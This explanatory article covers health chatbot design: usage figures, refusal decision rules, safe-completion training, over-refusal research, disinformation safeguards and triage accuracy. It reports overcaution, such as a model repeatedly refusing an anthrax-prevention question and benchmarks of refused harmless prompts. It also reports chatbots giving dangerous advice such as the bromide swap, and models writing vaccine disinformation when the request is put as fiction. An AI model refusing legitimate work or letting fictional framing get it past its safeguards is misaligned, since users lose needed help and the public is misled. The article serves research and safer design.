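# Designing health chatbots: refusals, evidence labels and avoiding a pseudoscientific style

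## How health chatbots produce answers and how the answers go wrong

A health chatbot is a conversational system, built on a large language model, that the public uses to ask health questions. The term covers products made for that purpose as well as general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, where many people type in their symptoms. Developers have to decide which questions to answer and which to refuse, how an answer should convey the strength of the evidence, and how to keep the writing from looking more scientific than its content deserves. Those decisions depend on how the systems produce text and how that text goes wrong.

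### How many people use them

The most widely quoted figure, 40 million people a day, comes from OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) and refers to ChatGPT users "globally". Axios saw the report before its release, and its *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) gets this right. Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* and Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) also credit OpenAI, but the first describes the users as Americans and the second as US adults using ChatGPT Health, a product then less than two months old. The mistake is easy to make because the OpenAI report's subtitle concerns Americans and many of its other figures cover only the United States.

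It would be implausible for 40 million people to consult ChatGPT about health every day in the US alone. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found in June that 29% of US adults use AI chatbots for health information at least monthly. That is somewhat under 80 million people, and about half of them would have to consult ChatGPT daily to reach that figure.

Worldwide use has grown since. In January OpenAI reported that one in four of its 800 million regular users, or about 200 million people, asked about healthcare in a given week. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) put the weekly number above 230 million in June, and OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put it above 300 million five weeks later. Such a large jump in five weeks suggests that the June figure was already out of date or that the company had changed how it counted.

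Independent surveys are a better guide than OpenAI's to how many people use AI for health. OpenAI reported in January that three in five US adults had used AI for their health in the previous three months, but Axios describes the company's survey as one of ChatGPT users, which would raise the share. In *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Use is most common among adults under 30 (44%, against 17% of those 65 and over), although NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* found the biggest increases among people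 45 and older and first-time users.

In the Pew survey, 47% of these users called the information extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it of little or no help. But satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy. Marvin Kopka, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Berlin, said in Live Science's *'Rectal garlic insertion for immune support'* that people without expertise cannot judge whether an answer is correct. They often have nobody to ask, either. By OpenAI's count, seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside ordinary clinic hours.

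### How a model produces an answer

A large language model is a program that calculates how likely each possible word, or part of a word, is to come next in a given text. It answers a question by picking a likely word, adding it to the text and calculating again until the answer is complete. The calculation uses billions of numerical settings. Developers first adjust these settings by having the model predict enormous amounts of existing text. Then they have people or other models grade sample answers, and adjust the settings again to make answers like those graded well more likely. Many current models also write working notes before they reply.

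This procedure does not require the model to check claims against the evidence. Its answers about common illnesses are mostly right because the training text contains many correct statements about them and the graders reward such statements. Where the text is sparse or slanted, the model still produces fluent sentences. *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), an explainer for doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*, attributes biased results to biased training data. Epocrates summarises a study of chatbots and medical misinformation by Tiller and colleagues, who think that word prediction may also explain why wrong answers so often sound authoritative.

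An experiment in *The Lancet Digital Health* gives some support to this idea. Live Science reports that the researchers gave 20 models more than 3.4 million prompts containing medical misinformation. The models accepted false claims about 9% of the time when they were written in the casual language of an internet forum, but 46% of the time when the same claims were in formal clinical language, such as a hospital discharge note advising cold milk for a bleeding oesophagus. Appeals such as "everyone knows this works" made the models less likely to accept a claim. Mahmud Omar, one of the researchers, concludes that models have learned to discount the tricks of online argument but treat clinical wording as a sign of authority. This is an interpretation, because the experiment measured only what the models accepted, but the gap between 9% and 46% is hard to explain without some effect of style.

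### Where a developer can act

Developers can change a chatbot's answers most fundamentally through training. OpenAI works with more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 sample answers. They mark where an answer sounds too confident or misses a reason to seek care, and researchers turn their comments into scoring guides, called rubrics, to measure each new model. The company then asked one group of physicians to answer typical health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a second group to compare those answers with the models'. The second group rated the answers from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model available to free users since May 2026, above the physicians' answers. OpenAI also runs automated monitors over live conversations, and it reports that the share of health answers with a flagged factual problem fell by 71% in two months. The company gives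 no starting rate, so the number of faulty answers that remain is unknown.

Other interventions do not change the model itself. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the developer places before every conversation, for example to ask about other medicines before discussing a dose. A developer can rewrite it in minutes, though a model may follow it unevenly. Retrieval means fetching documents while answering, so that the model can use and cite a current guideline, but any faults in the documents carry over into the answer. Filter models are separate, usually smaller models that read the user's question or the draft answer and can block it, replace it or add something to it, such as a crisis line number. Training, instructions and filters that limit what a model says, or add safety content to it, are all called guardrails.

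The last place to act is the interface, meaning the buttons, labels, links and permission requests around the text. Early in 2026 OpenAI gave some users a separate space in ChatGPT for health, and found that more than 70% of their health conversations took place outside it. A food allergy would come up, for example, while someone was planning meals. A guardrail that works only in the health section of a product will therefore miss most health questions. Since July, US users have been able to connect their medical records and let ChatGPT draw on them in any conversation. By default, ChatGPT asks for permission first.

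### True claims and well-supported claims

A claim is true if it describes the world accurately, and well supported if good studies, taken together, give strong reason to believe it. A claim can be one without being the other. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in the early 1980s that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, they were right, but little research supported the idea yet, and a careful doctor had reason to wait for more evidence.

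Hormone treatment after the menopause shows the reverse. For years, studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones, and many doctors concluded that hormones protect the heart. But the women who chose hormones already tended to be healthier and better off. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people by chance to the treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. The groups then start out alike on average, even in respects that nobody thought to measure, so a difference too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the treatment caused it. When the Women's Health Initiative, a large American trial, randomly assigned women to hormones or placebo, the expected protection did not appear.

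A single trial can still mislead if it was small or badly run, or if its result was due to chance. In a systematic review, researchers fix a question and the rules for including studies in advance, search for every study that fits, judge the quality of each, and combine the results. This prevents them from picking only the studies they like. A review can't correct the flaws in poor trials, so reviewers commonly also grade how certain each finding is, often with a system called GRADE.

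A chatbot's answer therefore has two things to get right: the claim, and the amount of confidence the claim deserves.

### Four kinds of failure

Most bad health answers fail in at least one of these ways:

- Withholding useful information. A parent asks how much paracetamol a child of a given weight can take, and the chatbot replies only that a doctor can advise.
- Giving wrong or dangerous information. A volunteer working through a test case told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about a "terrible headache", and it suggested a migraine and rest in a dark room, advice that might kill the patient, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.
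- Misstating how certain the evidence is. A chatbot tells a user that a herbal extract "prevents" colds when the only support is one small trial.
- Sounding scientific without support. Chatbots told users about an invented illness as if it were real, after papers describing it appeared with the line "this entire paper is made up", as The Nightly's *Medical advice from AI chatbots under microscope in study* recounts.

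The measured rate of such failures depends heavily on the test. The headline figure in AIhub's *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing* (2026) comes from testing the free versions available in February 2025 with prompts that researchers wrote to push chatbots towards misleading answers. AIhub defends the test as realistic because most people use free versions and few word their questions carefully. This defence is only partly convincing, because a carelessly worded question differs from one designed to mislead, and free users of ChatGPT now get a much stronger model.

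### The man who replaced salt with bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-known case of harm. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. His blood test seemed to show too much chloride, but this was a false reading caused by bromide, a chemical relative of chloride that doctors once used as a sedative. Bromide damages the nervous system in excess. His level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, and the normal range ends at 7.3.

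After treatment, the man was able to explain that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and noticed that all the advice was about cutting down on sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment with cutting out chloride. He consulted ChatGPT, bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He recovered over a three-week hospital stay.

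What ChatGPT told him is uncertain. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* says the chatbot suggested the swap, but the case report says only that he had read that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". His doctors never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its answer included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. The most likely fault is therefore that the chatbot gave him a statement that is true in chemistry but dangerous when applied to food. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) argues more broadly that when no record of a conversation exists outside the company's platform, doctors can't correct the chatbot's answer and researchers can't examine it.

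In August 2025, a reporter for Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* asked OpenAI about the case. A spokesperson pointed to the service terms, under which ChatGPT is not for diagnosing or treating any condition. Futurism's *Bro Moment* reports that journalists at 404 Media tried to recreate the exchange and ChatGPT readily recommended bromide again.

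In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. By then, in October 2026, none of the four repeated the mistake. Illingworth thought the answers were good and that the remaining problem was omissions, which a reader has no way of noticing. This was one writer's informal test, too small to show how often either kind of error occurs.

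### Why one repair can cause another fault

Suppose a developer responds to the bromide case with a filter that blocks every answer mentioning sodium bromide. The chatbot would no longer give anyone the idea of eating it, but it also couldn't answer questions about sodium bromide as a cleaning chemical. The filter would also create a new danger by withholding a warning from someone who has already put sodium bromide on their food and asks whether it is safe.

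A chatbot that is bad at telling cases apart can be too cautious in some and not cautious enough in others. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health on 60 scenarios. According to Digital Health, it recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies and sent 64.8% of low-risk cases to immediate care. Making it more cautious overall would lower the first number but raise the second. To lower both, it has to distinguish the cases better. For the salt question, it can do this by asking about the user's purpose. Eichenberger and colleagues presumed that a medical professional would have asked the man why he wanted to replace chloride. With one extra message, a chatbot can ask whether the substitute is for food or for cleaning, then warn the first person and help the second.

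## Deciding when to answer, answer in part or refuse

A chatbot can answer a question in full, refuse it, or give as much useful information as is safe and leave out the dangerous part. Researchers call the third option a safe completion, or a partial answer. A list of forbidden topics is a poor way to choose between these options, as the example of sodium bromide shows. The developer has to weigh an answer's benefits against its possible harms for everyone likely to ask the same question.

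### A rule for choosing

Let p be the chance that a full answer leads to harm, H the size of that harm, and B the benefit when no harm follows. On average, answering is worth (1 − p)B − pH. If refusing is worth nothing either way, a full answer beats a refusal when (1 − p)B is larger than pH, which rearranges to

p < B / (B + H).

Suppose the harm would be 50 times as large as the benefit (B = 1 and H = 50). The threshold is then 1/51, or about 2%, and a system that can only answer or refuse should refuse whenever the chance of harm is higher.

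A third option could be a partial answer that keeps 70% of the benefit and only 5% of the harm. Its average value is 0.7(1 − p) − 2.5p, which makes it the best choice when p is between about 0.6% and 22%. A full answer is better below that range, and refusing is better above it.

| Chance of harm | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 | Full answer |
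| 1% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0 | Partial answer |
| 5% | −1.55 | 0.54 | 0 | Partial answer |
| 30% | −14.30 | −0.26 | 0 | Refusal |

These numbers are illustrative, and p is especially hard to estimate. It describes everyone who types similar words, and the developer rarely learns what they did next. Serious harm is rare enough that a sample of several hundred conversations may contain no cases. An estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, and in this example, changing p from 0.5% to 5% changes the decision from a full answer to a partial one.

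The rule is still useful because it shows which facts matter, such as how much of the harm a partial answer removes. If the partial answer left half of the harm instead of 5%, it would be the best choice only for p between about 1.2% and 2.7%, and there would be little reason to build it.

Refusing can also do harm. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Health-ORSC-Bench* that people who meet repeated refusals may turn to less reliable sources, and that a refusal could be very harmful to someone describing an emergency. If a refusal does half as much damage as an answer would do good, the threshold for choosing a full answer over a refusal rises from 2% to about 3%. H should include only the harm that the answer adds, and repeating a warning from the leaflet in a medicine packet adds almost none.

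The rule also gives the value of a clarifying question. Suppose 10% of the people who ask about sodium bromide want to eat it and would be harmed by a full answer, while the rest want it for cleaning. Without asking, the chatbot does best with a partial answer, worth 0.38 on average. If it first asks about the purpose and everyone replies honestly, it can give 90% of them a full answer worth 1. The average is then 0.9, even if the others get nothing. This gain depends on honesty. People who would poison themselves by accident have no reason to lie, but people who want to poison others do.

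### When the harm could be catastrophic

If H is a million times B, the threshold falls to about one in a million, and nobody can estimate p that precisely. Anthropic faced this problem with its model Claude Fable 5, which outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology questions at launch because someone might use the model to develop a biological weapon, even though it knew many of the blocked questions would be harmless.

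Under the block, when a filter model detected a biology question, the system passed it to Claude Opus 5, a capable model with weaker biological skills, instead of refusing outright. This is another kind of partial answer, in which the developer limits the ability of the model that answers. It withholds the most dangerous expertise from everyone, but ordinary users lose little because Opus 5 can explain a blood test well enough.

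In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the filter. It rewrote the rules that separate permitted from restricted content, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the filter. In the company's tests, biology questions triggered the switch to Opus 5 about 85% less often, and users should notice the difference when asking about symptoms or lab results. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic reports only the relative reduction, so the share of health questions that still trigger the filter is unknown.

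Fable 5 itself seldom refuses harmless requests. Anthropic found "very low rates of over-refusal" when it tested the model on its usage policy and on user wellbeing. A developer who tests the model without the filters around it would therefore miss most of the refusals users encounter.

Dangerous-sounding words can still make a model refuse ordinary medical work. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 to sort 5,000 health conversations by topic. It repeatedly refused to process one of them, a question about the best preventive treatment for anthrax during an outbreak in rural Mongolia. Anthrax is a potential weapon, but answering a question about preventing the disease has a large benefit and adds very little risk.

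### Training a model to give partial answers

Developers used to train models mainly to recognise requests they should refuse. This approach is weak because the decision depends on how the request sounds. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example from OpenAI's o3, which was trained this way. They asked it twice for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. o3 supplied everything when the wording was neutral but refused completely when it sounded slightly more suspicious.

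The OpenAI researchers developed safe-completion training as an alternative and used it for GPT-5. In the first stage, they give a model the safety policy and a user's request, and record its working notes and answer. Another model removes the unsafe answers. The researchers then train the model on the remaining examples without the policy, so it learns to apply the policy from memory. The examples teach it to choose between a direct answer, a partial answer that stays general, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives.

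The second stage is reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own graded answers. Two grading models score each answer from 0 to 1, one for helpfulness (h) and the other for safety (s). The reward is the product:

reward = h × s.

Suppose a complete but dangerous answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and a good partial answer scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the partial answer. Adding them would give the dangerous answer 1 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would barely favor the refusal. Minor violations lower the safety score only partly, so more serious mistakes receive larger penalties. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a risk or offering a safer route to the user's goal.

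This reward does not depend on how likely the user is to cause harm, so the difficulty lies in writing a policy that defines unsafe text rather than in guessing people's intentions. OpenAI's policy on wrongdoing rules out answers that would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action". The model may give a broad overview of how thieves steal cars, for example, but not detailed instructions. Intent still matters in extreme cases, so if the user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

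Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a smaller model that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related requests from real ChatGPT traffic. The version with safe-completion training was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on the rest. Its safe answers were somewhat more helpful. In a second comparison, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones, but these two models differ in many ways besides their safety training.

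Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, largely agreed with the automated grades. In the controlled comparison, they rated 90% of answers safe after the new training and 87% after refusal training. They found the answers from the new training more helpful in 53% of pairs and less helpful in 30%. This is the best evidence in the paper because it doesn't rely on graders that are based on the same assumptions as the training.

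The largest gain in helpfulness was on malicious requests, where the new version scored more than one point higher on a scale from 1 to 4. The scale gives a bare refusal 1 by definition and safety advice 2, so much of this gain came from the model explaining itself instead of simply declining. The requests also concerned crime, sexual content, hate and private data, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary questions on medicines or symptoms. The test closest to health used 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. On these prompts, safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point and left safety unchanged.

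### Partial answers that are still dangerous

A partial answer is useful only if the omitted part carries most of the danger. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 115 tasks. They wrote harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of each task and reworded the ambiguous one four times, for 805 prompts in all. Because the task stays the same, a change in the model's behaviour is more likely to reflect the user's apparent intention than the topic.

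They scored 20 models on a combination of helpfulness and safety, calculated like OpenAI's reward except that each answer counts as either safe or unsafe. GPT-5.4 scored highest on the ambiguous prompts, with 0.63 out of 1, and the average was 0.48. When a model stayed safe on both versions of a task, its score was only 0.04 lower on the ambiguous version than on the harmless one. Most of the loss therefore came from unsafe answers rather than excessive caution.

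For a developer, the most useful finding is that answers were unsafe much less often when they turned the request into a safer task and helped with that task in concrete detail than when they gave a general overview of the risky topic. Such overviews were often unsafe even when they gave no instructions, because they could still reveal a mechanism or a weak point. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers, and few of the tasks were medical, but the distinction carries over to health.

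Suppose someone asks how to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative, in three days after using it for years. If the chatbot gives a general overview of how people get through sudden withdrawal, it leaves out the details but still goes along with a dangerous plan. It would be more useful to say less about the three-day plan, explain that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, describe how doctors reduce the dose gradually, and help the person prepare questions for the prescriber.

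A simple count of refusals doesn't show this difference. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, nine of 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts and gave partial help with at least 10% of them. The partial help ranged from redirecting the user toward harmless information to giving a full laboratory procedure with a disclaimer. To find out whether partial answers work, a developer has to read them or have a reliable grader do so.

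### Why models refuse harmless questions

Over-refusal is partly a side effect of the way training spreads. When developers teach a model to refuse one request, its behaviour on similar requests changes too. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, express this as

change in the chance of refusing x′ ∝ K(x′, x),

where x is the request used in training, x′ is another request, and K measures how similar the two are to the model. More exactly, K is large when the answers to both depend on the same internal settings in the same way. "How to kill a python process" is an innocent question about software, but it shares words with a violent one. The researchers found that K was high between dangerous requests and harmless ones that merely looked dangerous, and that ordinary safety training did not reduce it. Refusals of the two kinds therefore rose together. Early in the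 training of one small model, even an ordinary question had a refusal probability of about 10%.

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a stage before safety training:

1. They collect 250 harmless requests that look dangerous and 500 that really are dangerous.
2. They take the model's internal representation of each request, a list of numbers, from a layer about halfway through its calculation.
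3. They adjust the model so that requests from the same group have similar representations and requests from different groups have dissimilar ones. The pairs that the model confuses most get the strongest push, and the later layers stay fixed.
4. They then run ordinary safety training, with 20,000 normal examples and 1,000 dangerous requests paired with safe responses.

Llama-3-8B's answer rate on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, rose from 59% to 85%, while its safety score fell only from 93% to 91%. Qwen2.5-7B's answer rate rose from 34% to 71%. But Llama also lost six percentage points on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and five on a harder science test. Lu and colleagues call the loss of general ability slight. It could matter more for a health chatbot, because a model that refuses less but knows less may give wrong answers to questions it would previously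 have refused.

Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, work on the notes that a model writes before its answer. They found that the notes of several open models usually avoided any harmful reading of a request, and when the notes did turn harmful, the answer tended to follow. The notes did little to settle what an ambiguous request meant. Their method trains the model to explore the dangerous reading and still answer safely:

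1. The model writes its notes and then its answer.
2. If the training request is harmful, the notes earn a reward for exploring the harmful reading, up to a limit, and the answer earns a separate reward for being safe.
3. If the request is harmless, the model earns a reward for being helpful.
4. Training applies each reward on harmful requests only to the part of the text that earned it.

The last step was essential. When the researchers gave the notes and the answer a single combined reward, the notes became more and more harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests got worse. With separate rewards, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with willingness to answer harmless prompts, compared with 0.892 when only the safety of its answer was rewarded. The gain is modest, and the researchers achieved it by averaging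 the parameters from four training runs. A developer who adopts the method would also have to hide the notes from users, because the model deliberately explores harmful plans in them.

Both methods come from experiments with small models and general safety prompts, so their value for a large health chatbot is uncertain. There is better evidence that a model can avoid both needless refusals and harmful answers. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) examined 21 models that anyone can download and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless prompts and producing harmful text. Qwen-2.5-7B rarely did either. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still complied harmfully with 12% of toxic ones.

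OR-Bench found a strong link between safety and over-refusal, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Different definitions of safety probably explain much of its disagreement with Al Hasan and Biswas. OR-Bench treats a model as safer the more toxic prompts it refuses, so a model that refuses everything looks perfectly safe. Al Hasan and Biswas also count a harmless answer to a toxic prompt as safe, which is closer to what a developer wants from partial answers.

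### Refusals caused by retrieved text

A chatbot with retrieval can also over-refuse because of the documents it fetches, which the model reads along with the question. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) paired harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some of them harmful. In one medical example, the user asks how doctors evaluate chest pain, and a passage about faking a medical certificate for euthanasia appears among the useful ones.

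Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions in this test, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and chemical and medical questions were among the worst affected. The researchers calculated the difference between Llama's average internal state when it answered harmless questions and when it refused them. Adding this difference to Llama's internal state as it wrote, a technique called steering, cut refusals to 4.3%.

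The 53.4% figure may be too high because the instructions told the models to use only the supplied passages. If those passages were useless, a model that said it could not answer was following instructions, but the grader may have recorded a refusal. A developer can easily check for this effect by asking the same questions with and without retrieval. If refusals appear only with retrieval, cleaning up the document collection is a more direct fix than changing the model.

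### Health-ORSC-Bench

Health-ORSC-Bench is the largest test of over-refusal on health topics, with 31,920 prompts. It started from 2,306 harmful health requests in seven existing collections. GPT-5 sorted these requests into the seven categories in the table below, such as self-harm and drug abuse. Sixteen people checked a sample of 196, and most of them agreed on the category in 92% of cases.

Kimi K2, an open model with few safety restrictions, then rewrote the requests into 39,886 prompts meant to be harmless but look suspicious. The researchers kept the prompts that at least four of seven filter models classified as harmless.

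Zhang and colleagues ran 30 models and used the results to sort the prompts by difficulty. The easy set has 5,000 prompts that fewer than four models refused, the medium set has 5,000 that five to nine refused, and the hard set has 1,000 that ten or more refused. These are the refusal rates of four well-known models on the hard set:

| Category | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen-Max |
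|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical harm | 83.5% | 83.5% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Drug abuse | 60.0% | 53.3% | 29.3% | 1.3% |
| Health privacy | 69.3% | 61.9% | 34.1% | 0% |
| Medical misinformation | 68.3% | 41.7% | 61.7% | 0% |
| Mental abuse | 61.4% | 38.2% | 61.8% | 0% |
| Self-harm | 77.5% | 36.6% | 39.4% | 0% |
| Unqualified medical advice | 52.7% | 43.6% | 52.7% | 0% |
| All prompts | 66.8% | 50.1% | 46.9% | 0.1% |

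The highest overall refusal rate was 81.1%, for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Four of the five specialised medical models refused less than 15% of the prompts, but they also refused fewer of the original harmful requests. Qwen-Max refused almost none of the prompts and gave useful, safe answers to about 70% of them, but it too refused fewer harmful requests than the GPT, Gemini and Llama models.

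GPT-5 refused two thirds of the prompts in the hard set, which contains only prompts that at least ten of 30 models had already refused. This figure therefore doesn't show how often it refuses harmless health questions in general. If the same 30 models were used to select the prompts and then tested on them, as appears to be the case, their average refusal rate had to be at least one third, regardless of how often they refuse other prompts. It was 42%. The differences between models are more informative than the rates themselves, but they also depend on which models were used to select the prompts.

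The prompts themselves are a bigger problem. Kimi K2 was told to use scientific or metaphorical language, avoid any words about harm or risk, and "retain the original prompt intention". A rewrite that follows these instructions disguises a harmful request without making it harmless. One supposedly benign prompt is a request for help "reframing dermoscopy hues so they buttress an illusory melanocytic story". Dermoscopy means examining skin through a magnifier, and the request seems to be for a way to make images support a false finding about a mole. Fifteen models refused, and they may have been right.

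The checks were too weak to catch such cases. A prompt could stay in the test even if three of the seven filters judged it harmful, and people checked the categories of the original requests but not whether the rewrites were harmless. When Zhang and colleagues later had Grok-4 grade the answers, it also classified the intention behind each prompt, and its categories for the hard set included malicious ones. Few patients would write in this style, so the test measures how chatbots handle strange wording more than how they handle everyday questions.

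Counting refusals by keyword adds another error. The researchers searched the answers for typical refusal phrases, but a good partial answer may begin with "I can't help with that part" and continue with a page of useful advice. GPT-5's safe-completion training encourages such answers. The published results suggest double counting, because the GPT, Claude and Gemini models had high rates of both refusals and useful, safe answers to the same prompts. A keyword search can also miss refusals. The researchers found almost none by Qwen-Max, although about 30% of its answers were unsafe or gave no direct help.

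The models are also out of date. Newer ones have replaced GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro since Zhang and colleagues published the final paper in July 2026. Tests of later models with more realistic questions give very different refusal rates. Flathers and colleagues ran 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health. Claude Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written from a clinician's point of view. Claude Fable 5 refused three (0.5%), and the other 18 refused none. In *HealMed* (2026), a test of open medical questions in nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall but 2% in Zulu, so a developer who tests only in English could miss a problem in other languages.

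These low rates include only complete refusals. Flathers and colleagues counted empty replies that the company's software marked as refused, and *HealMed* counted replies that declined and gave no substantive information. An evasive answer that only recommends seeing a doctor might not count as a refusal in either study. But the difference from Health-ORSC-Bench is too large for this to explain all of it. Complete refusals of ordinary health questions are now rare, and a developer should use the hard set to look for weak spots, not to estimate how often users get a refusal.

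### Requests to write health disinformation

Some requests call for a refusal or an answer that corrects the false claim. These include requests for disinformation, which is false content meant to mislead. A persuasive article claiming that vaccines cause autism can harm many people who never used the chatbot, and it gives the person asking little that an accurate article would not.

*Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms* (Modi, Alex and colleagues, April 2026) compares six public chatbots. In late November 2025, the researchers sent each chatbot 90 requests on six false health claims. A third of the requests were direct, and the rest used a character or a fictional setting. Two reviewers counted an answer as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact without a correction or disclaimer.

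ChatGPT and Claude produced no disinformation. Gemini rejected all 30 direct requests but complied with 58 of the 60 indirect ones. Copilot, Grok and Meta AI produced disinformation in 60% to 73% of all cases, including about half or more of the direct requests. Gemini's guardrail clearly responded to the wording of the request. A false article about vaccines is just as misleading once someone copies it out of the story, so checking the finished text should catch cases that checking the request misses.

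Copilot and ChatGPT behaved very differently although they ran on closely related models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 respectively. The cause may be the newer model version or the instructions and filters each company adds, and the study can't separate the two. Guardrails can also get worse over time. Copilot rejected every direct request in a similar test in 2023 but complied with 14 of 30 this time, so developers have to repeat such tests after each update.

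The comparison covers six well-known claims, in English, over four days. All the requests sought disinformation, so the perfect scores of ChatGPT and Claude don't measure how often they would refuse someone with a good reason to ask, such as a teacher who wants examples of false health claims for a lesson.

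## Recognising emergencies and advising how soon to seek care

When someone describes symptoms to a chatbot, the most important part of the answer is often how soon to see a doctor. Doctors and nurses call this judgement triage. A chatbot does it whenever it writes "book an appointment this week" or "this should pass by itself", even if its developer never planned a triage feature.

### Triage levels and the cost of each mistake

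A triage scale divides urgency into a few levels. Most of the studies below use four: monitor the problem at home, see a doctor within a week or a few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and get emergency care now. American hospitals use the five-level Emergency Severity Index, and *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* (2026) uses six levels for patients' messages to their doctors. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and over-triage means advising more urgent care than it needs.

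Under-triage can delay treatment that a person needs within hours or minutes. Over-triage causes the user worry, expense and an unnecessary trip, and it affects other patients by crowding emergency departments. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) links this crowding to higher mortality and poorer care. Too many false alarms can also lead people to ignore real ones, as happens with alarms and software alerts in hospitals.

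The reasoning that weighs an answer against a refusal also gives a threshold here. If p is the chance of an emergency, M the harm of missing one and V the cost of an unnecessary visit, sending the person to hospital is better on average when

p > V / (V + M).

If a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a wasted visit, the threshold for sending someone to hospital is again about 2%. Among 1,000 people who each have a 3% chance of an emergency, this rule sends everyone to hospital, and 970 of them do not need it. A well-designed chatbot will therefore over-triage much more often than it under-triages. Over-triage is a fault when the chance of an emergency is close to zero, as with a mild sore throat.

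### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, began to test it. They wrote 30 cases in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood results. This gave them 60 vignettes, or short case descriptions. They presented each vignette under 16 conditions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether something made it hard to get care. Three physicians set the correct levels using published guidelines. For half the vignettes they accepted two neighbouring levels, and the other half had a single correct answer:

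| Correct advice | Answers | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

The headline figure of 52% for missed emergencies represents 33 of 64 answers about four vignettes, which cover only two illnesses, each described with and without measurements. Of the 33 misses, 28 involved asthma, and ChatGPT Health often justified its advice by noting that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In the other five, it recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, but still advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

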